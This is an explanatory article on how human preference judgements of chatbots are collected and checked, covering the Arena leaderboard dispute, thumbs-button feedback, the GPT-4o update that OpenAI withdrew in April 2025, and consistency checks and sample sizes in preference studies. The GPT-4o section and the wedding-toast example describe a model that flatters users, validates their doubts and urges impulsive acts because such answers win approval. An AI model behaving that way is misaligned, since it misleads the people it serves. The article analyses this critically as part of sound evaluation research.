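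The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations are a weak guide, and the paper reports them inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such gains depend on the size of the assumed differences between versions. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table if the standard error is 5. An 11-point advantage means winning about 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. That difference is tiny for a user, but it can change a model's rank when several models have similar scores.

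The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will reduce the error to about 5.5 points on average. Arena is therefore probably right that luck alone can't explain a large, lasting lead.

The gain from picking a better version doesn't fade. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble the product's users, but if they don't, a company that tests 27 versions may only find the one Arena's voters like best.

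#### Unequal sampling and access to data

Arena decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka, a smaller company, reached at most 3.3%. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together.

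Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. It also said that Singh and colleagues had wrongly put the share of open models at 8.8%, when it was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

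Extra appearances give a model's maker more prompts to learn from, though they don't necessarily bias the model's score, because an analysis can account for how often each pair met. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, replacing part of the ordinary training data with Arena data in two of them. The win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

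LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. But it is decent evidence that Arena data help a model with Arena-like prompts. LMArena has also claimed that companies can't prepare for future prompts because about 70% are fresh each month. By that figure, about 30% are not fresh, and in Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

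The last complaint was about the removal of models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts people submitted while it was active. In data that ended in January 2025, English had fallen from over 80% of prompts to nearly half, so a model that is strong in Russian might have scored higher if it had stayed. The researchers showed in a simulation that removing one of four models before the tasks changed could reorder the ranking, but they didn't show how much removals had distorted Arena's actual ranking.

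### Arena's present rules

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only publicly available models and some that are due for release within two weeks. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears, and usually gets more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the tests, and it publishes the result.

Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and withdraw them. It gives the company the results privately and shares conversation data with it. If the company then releases one of the models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a model's score appears before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

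Arena requires every comparison to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons to be between two public models. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can adjust these chances to protect the ranking or improve the user's experience. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits this example but still allows Arena to adjust the chances. Arena corrects for unequal sampling by reweighting votes when it calculates scores. It also now lists retired models publicly.

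Some of these rules match what Singh and colleagues wanted, especially the list of retired models. But they also called for Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private versions, suggesting three at a time. The current policy does neither, so a reader still can't tell whether a listed model was the only version its maker tested or the best of 27.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference in July 2026, which should help where voters can't check the facts. That month, it also introduced rankings by reward models trained on its users' votes. These can compare models without waiting for new votes, but they are likely to reproduce the voters' biases.

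### Thumbs buttons and two-answer prompts

Most people who use chatbots never visit a comparison site. The chatbots they use collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, or by occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better.

A thumbs button takes little space and doesn't interrupt anyone. Developers can also train on the clicks directly. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a pair of responses to compare. But the user doesn't see an alternative and usually has no reason to click, so the data depends heavily on what prompts people to click.

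Suppose 1,000 people get an answer that satisfies 900 of them. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the others click thumbs-down, the developer gets 9 positive clicks and 10 negative ones. Suppose a more flattering answer satisfies the same 900 people, but 3% of them click thumbs-up. The positive share of clicks rises from 47% to 73%, although no more people are satisfied.

A two-answer prompt avoids part of this problem because everyone who sees it is asked to choose and has an alternative to compare. But it interrupts people's work, and some will click whichever answer they read first. Image generators have a neater solution. Lambert describes how Midjourney produces several images for each request and learns from the one the user selects. Users have to choose an image anyway, so they have a reason to choose carefully.

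Public arenas and live products both record a user's reaction within moments of the answer. Suppose a best man pastes in his wedding toast and asks a chatbot what it thinks. The chatbot calls the toast hilarious, and he clicks thumbs-up. Nobody laughs at the wedding, but the product doesn't collect a second rating, so the only rating reflects how he felt about the praise, not whether the advice was good.

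Flattery is especially effective when the person who wrote a toast also asks the question about it and judges the answer. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether someone else should judge the responses for this reason. An outsider has less reason to enjoy the praise, but also knows less about what the user needed. Using an outsider is also impractical in long conversations, because the user has to continue from one of the answers.

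### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. By April 27, it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. On April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

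The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training used a weighted mixture of signals, so adding one could reduce the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, was "likely amplifying the shift". The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but the size of their effect is unknown because the company gave no percentage and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,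 the company had put more emphasis on feedback, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The pre-release tests failed partly because they relied on similar reactions. OpenAI gave the model to a few users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. Flattery that wins approval in training will probably win it in such a test too. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise gave their lowest ratings to the most accurate assistant.

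Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the results from users were good. It has since said that it will add such a test, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A developer could begin to measure long-term satisfaction by asking a random sample of users about the same answer a week later, after they have had time to use it.

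## Checking whether the answers measure a preference

A developer who has paid people to compare wedding toasts may want to know whether their clicks reflect what they like or something else, such as a confusing question. A designer can build several checks for this into the study. One is to ask people about the same toasts a week later, which can show whether their opinions lasted.

| Check | What the designer does | What a failure suggests |
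|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Watches a few people use the page and asks them to explain the question | The question or the page is unclear |
| Repeated items | Shows some pairs again later | Participants have weak preferences or none, or aren't paying attention |
| Reworded items | Asks the same thing in different words | The wording affects the answers |
| Swapped positions | Shows some pairs again with the sides reversed | Position affects the answers |
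| Items with known answers | Includes pairs in which one response is plainly broken | Participants aren't reading or have misunderstood the task |
| Two versions of the page | Randomly assigns participants to one version | The interface affects the result |

Starting with the pilot makes sense because a confusing question can cause failures in all the later checks. A pilot can also find people who understand the question differently. Someone who takes "the better toast" to mean the funnier one may give the same answers next week and pass every other check. For the most thorough studies, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 participants about how they interpret the criteria.

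### Repeated, reworded and swapped items

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that it is hard to check preferences against an expert's because two careful people can legitimately prefer different responses. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the first of two toasts. A careful participant and a careful expert then agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A participant who clicks at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert barely distinguishes careful participants from random ones. Comparing each participant's answers when a question is repeated works better, because someone with a settled preference gives the same answer nearly every time.

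A low repeat rate still has more than one explanation. Suppose a participant repeats 68% of their choices on a page without a tie button. They may have settled preferences but read only 60% of the pairs and click at random on the rest, so they pick their favourite 80% of the time. Or they may read every pair but have mild preferences, and also pick their favourite 80% of the time. In either case, they repeat their choice 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Pairs with known answers help to tell these cases apart, because only an inattentive participant should get many of them wrong.

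Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each participant's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per participant, which at 8% requires a task of about 190 items or more. In a study with 20 pairs per person, one or two repeats each can show how consistent the group is, but not which participants are unreliable.

A reworded question has to keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject a pair in which one version asks whether a response is accurate and the other asks whether it is accurate and complete. The designer should also repeat some items unchanged. If 20% of answers change after rewording and 15% change without it, the wording accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

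Items repeated with the sides swapped need to be compared with items repeated in their original order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two responses were from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again with the sides swapped, after at least 12 other items. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on whether the question concerned overall similarity, meaning or form, and their ratings never differed by more than one point. This is reassuring, although people may remember a rating after 12 items, and judging similarity is different from stating a preference. If the ratings had changed a lot, the researchers couldn't have told whether the swap or the delay was responsible.

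### Comparing two versions of the page

The most direct test of an interface is to change one feature and randomly assign people to the old or new version. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot responses, used a similar design. People compared the same pairs of responses with and without a label marking the advert, on otherwise identical pages, so any consistent difference between the two sets of answers should come from the label.

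If one system's toasts win 60% of comparisons on one page and 52% on another, the page affects which toasts people choose, but the experiment can't show which result is closer to what people want. The developer needs other evidence for that, such as which toast people choose for a real wedding.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in existing data. They found cases where the same person had rated similar prompts or their responses, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as an inconsistency. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. However, 70 of the 136 had the same prompt but different responses, so the participant may have had a good reason to rate them differently.

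The researchers kept 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They then sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine greeting | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
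| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 | Fix the page or screen participants |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political opinion | 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and the ratings spanned nearly the whole scale. It is hard to think of an opinion about the greeting itself that would explain this, though the ratings could have depended on any other responses shown with it.

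The percentages in the classification are much less informative. The researchers couldn't see what participants were thinking, so they judged whether a preference about each item was plausible. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their criteria for a non-attitude. They also classified only inconsistent cases, so the 25 non-attitudes can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, let alone in other datasets.

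The result also depends on the 15-point threshold. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, 54% differed by at least 15 points, but 21% differed by at least two standard deviations, based on how much each person's ratings usually differed between similar items. Even a large difference in ratings may not change which of two responses someone chooses. A person who rates a toast 95 one week and 75 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

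### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent, and more than half of the 240 cases came from the other four, where they expected ratings to differ.

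On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair consisted of two wordings of a question about how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously, and one participant rated one version 100 and the other 0. On average, people rated the two versions 79.6 and 64.7. Some may have thought rapidly increasing a reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms was more dangerous than maximising its power with automatic shutdown suppressed.

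Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. The two versions had almost identical average ratings, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of participants rated them more than 30 points apart. This looks more like inconsistency in individual participants' ratings than a shared reaction to wording. However, only one version included the phrase "without exploiting them", and the researchers had treated a similar statement of good intentions in a different pair as a real difference.

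One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. The study also didn't repeat prompts word for word, so we can't tell how much ratings would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

### What happens when inconsistent participants are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent participants flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but the numbers in their appendix are different. They repeatedly sampled five participants and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful. Compared with sampling from everyone, sampling from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and sampling from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them, but the paper doesn't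 explain the calculation.

This filter didn't use repeated or reworded items. For each participant and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random groups of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1, meaning that a participant's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, is interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But PluriHarms deliberately contains prompts of varying severity, so a participant who rates mild privacy questions 10 and serious ones 90 may get a ratio near 1. Someone who rates every privacy question about 90 will look very consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who distinguish carefully between prompts.

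Removing the less consistent half of participants also changes which views remain. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the filtered data is stricter. The researchers see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness, but the filter could equally be removing people with a sincere but more permissive view. A useful comparison would be to remove a random half of the participants and count how many verdicts flip.

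The researchers didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they call an open question. Their results still give developers a reason to include repeated items in a study. Screening participants by background is unlikely to replace repeated items, because demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

### Whether better noise models would be enough

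One objection is that developers don't need to classify answers if they use a better model of the noise. For example, an analyst can add a consistency term, k, for each participant to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(a − b))

A participant who clicks at random has a k of 0, so their answers have no effect on the estimated scores. More complex models can also account for differences between items.

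Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are useful, but reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer that reflects no opinion but rewrite a question whose wording changes the answer. They add that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as they believe the PluriHarms errors do.

The reply's point about direction is less convincing than its point about treatment. An analyst could add a term for how strict each participant is, but if everyone saw the same wording, no formula can recover how they would have answered a different one. An analyst using the consistency term can also mistake unusual taste for carelessness. Someone who always prefers short toasts, when most people prefer long ones, will fit the group's scores badly and get a low k. Repeated items would show that this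 person's choices are stable, so better models work best alongside better checks.

### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) provides some direct evidence of how often people change their minds about which of two responses is better, which ratings can't show. For a query from their own ChatGPT history, participants compared a response that used remembered information about them with one that didn't. They could say that either was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were about the same.

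Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers.

| Original answer | Preferred the same response again | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Someone who clicked the five buttons at random would choose the same side 40% of the time, so even the slight preferences probably contain some information. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but it could be chance (p is about 0.17). The intervals and the p-value treat the judgments as independent, although only ten people made them.

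A person whose second answer didn't match their first may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Switching from "slightly better" to a tie is a much smaller change than switching from "much better" to preferring the other response. Publishing the full table of first and second answers would show how many changes were of each kind.

Strong preferences also made up a larger share of the repeated choices (61%) than of the choices in the main study (43%). If the retest rates hold for everyone, about 65% of the main study's choices would stay on the same side.

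### What is lost by dropping weak preferences

Because of the retest, the researchers used only the clear preferences to build and test their reward model. Of 821 judgments that passed their quality checks, 148 were ties and 382 were slight preferences. That left 291 clear preferences, or 35% of the judgments.

The discarded slight preferences were noisier but still informative. If participants always choose one of the two sides, a repeat rate of 73.9% for strong preferences means that they pick their favourite about 85% of the time, and a rate of 58.6% for slight preferences means about 71%. By the usual sample-size arithmetic, about 2.8 slight preferences then provide as much information as one strong preference. The 382 slight preferences would be equivalent to about 138 strong ones, so dropping them would lose about a third of the information in all 673 preferences. This estimate is rough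 because it ignores ties and relies on a small retest.

Dropping slight preferences can also change which system wins. Suppose system A wins 20 of 30 strong preferences and 20 of 50 slight ones. The two systems tie overall with 40 wins each, but a developer who keeps only the strong preferences will choose A, which won 67% of them. This could happen if a few people love A's jokes while more people slightly prefer a plainer toast.

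The filter also gives more influence to people who express themselves strongly. It would discard nearly all the answers from people like the participant in Peng and colleagues' study who hardly ever chose "much better". A safer approach is to keep every answer, give the weak ones less weight, and report the result with and without the weak answers.

A reward model tested only on clear preferences also has an easier task than it will in use. The model in this study predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly. That is close to the 73.9% that participants repeated, but it doesn't mean the model is as good as possible. If people pick their favourite 85% of the time, a model that always identified the favourite would predict their choices correctly 85% of the time.

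### How many participants are needed

Participants' answers contain random error, so a study also needs enough of them. Suppose a developer wants to detect a win rate of 55% rather than 50%, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. A slightly more exact version of the formula used earlier for baselines gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

This assumes that the judgments are independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes jokes will favour the funnier system in many pairs, so the developer learns less from 20 of that person's judgments than from one judgment each from 20 people.

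The within-person correlation measures this resemblance. A correlation of 0.05 sounds tiny, but it means that individual participants' underlying win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If each participant makes m judgments and the correlation is r, the developer has to multiply the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 judgments per participant and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The developer then needs 783 × 1.95, or about 1,527 judgments, from 77 participants.

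| Judgments per participant | Judgments needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 5 | 940 | 188 |
| 10 | 1,136 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,527 | 77 |
| 50 | 2,702 | 55 |
| 100 | 4,659 | 47 |

Asking each person for more judgments soon stops helping. Even with unlimited judgments per person, the study would need about 40 participants. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the study would need 188 participants with 20 judgments each. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation, but the estimate from a small pilot may be far off, so it is wise to plan for a higher value as well.

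More participants can't make up for having too few prompts. Repeated items don't add new judgments, so the developer shouldn't count them towards the total.

Comparing two versions of a page takes many more people. Detecting a difference between a system's win rate of 50% on one page and 55% on the other takes about 1,560 independent judgments per page. With 20 judgments per participant and a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same participant, that is 153 people per page, or 306 in all. Having each person use both pages can reduce this number, because a person's general liking for one system affects their results on both. However, what people learn on one page may change how they use the other.

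### High agreement with a shared bias

High agreement doesn't show that participants' answers are right, because the same page may have misled everyone.

Fixing a biased page can lower agreement between participants. Suppose a rating is the sum of three independent parts: how much people would like the toast on a good page, a distortion the page causes in everyone's ratings, and personal variation. Their variances are 1, 1 and 0.5. The correlation between two participants' ratings is the shared variance divided by the total, or (1 + 1) / 2.5 = 0.80. If the designer removes the distortion, the correlation falls to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

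| | Distorting page | Corrected page |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two participants' ratings | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between one rating and how much people would like the toast on a good page | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Participants agree with each other less when they use the corrected page, but their ratings better reflect what they like, so a designer who chose the page with higher agreement would choose the wrong one. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because averaging removes personal variation but not the distortion.

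Averaging ratings can also make people seem to agree more than they do. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated language models' responses. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967, and the reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996. The correlations were already very high here, but if they had been only 0.5, the nine-person average would still have had a reliability of 0.90. Both figures could also be high because all nine people shared a bias.

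The same limit applies to split-half reliability, which measures how well results from one random half of the data match those from the other. It was 0.975 in *LLMAdBench* with the advertising label and 0.966 without it. The researchers reasonably conclude that the overall preferences are reproducible. But both halves would share any distortion from the page, as they would when Bai and colleagues split their preference data.

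Finding a bias that raters share requires a deliberate change to what they compare. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included three pairs of responses with different content but matching headings, lists and other formatting. People rated these pairs 1.75 to 2.50 for similarity in meaning, below the average of 2.62 for ordinary low-similarity pairs. But they rated them 2.13 to 2.63 for overall similarity, compared with 2.13 for the ordinary pairs. Formatting seems to have raised the overall ratings, though three pairs are few. The raters weren't necessarily mistaken, because the instructions allowed them to consider presentation. A designer who suspects a shared bias can test for it with pairs built this way.

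### What to report

Other people can judge an interface only if they know what participants saw and what the researchers did with the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend publishing the results of consistency checks with the dataset. A full account should include:

- the exact question, instructions, examples and answer options, with a screenshot or working copy of the page
- who took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what they told them about the study's purpose
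- how the researchers chose the prompts, responses and baseline
- the order and layout of the responses, and any descriptions or help on the page
- the numbers of participants, prompts and judgments per participant, and how the analysis allowed for several judgments by one person
- how many people and judgments the researchers removed, why, and the results with and without them
- how they treated ties and weak preferences
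- the results of repeated, reworded and swapped items, including how many there were and how long participants waited between them
- any other versions of the page or question they tried, and what they found

Readers need the denominator to interpret a percentage. For example, they can't tell what the 18.6% in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper measures without knowing how many prompts changed and out of how many.

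Ideally, researchers should also publish each judgment with an anonymous participant number, the position of each response, the time taken and the version of the page. Others could then estimate the within-person correlation, test for position effects or try a different rule for ties. If the prompts contain private conversations, researchers can leave out the text and publish the rest, provided it doesn't identify anyone.
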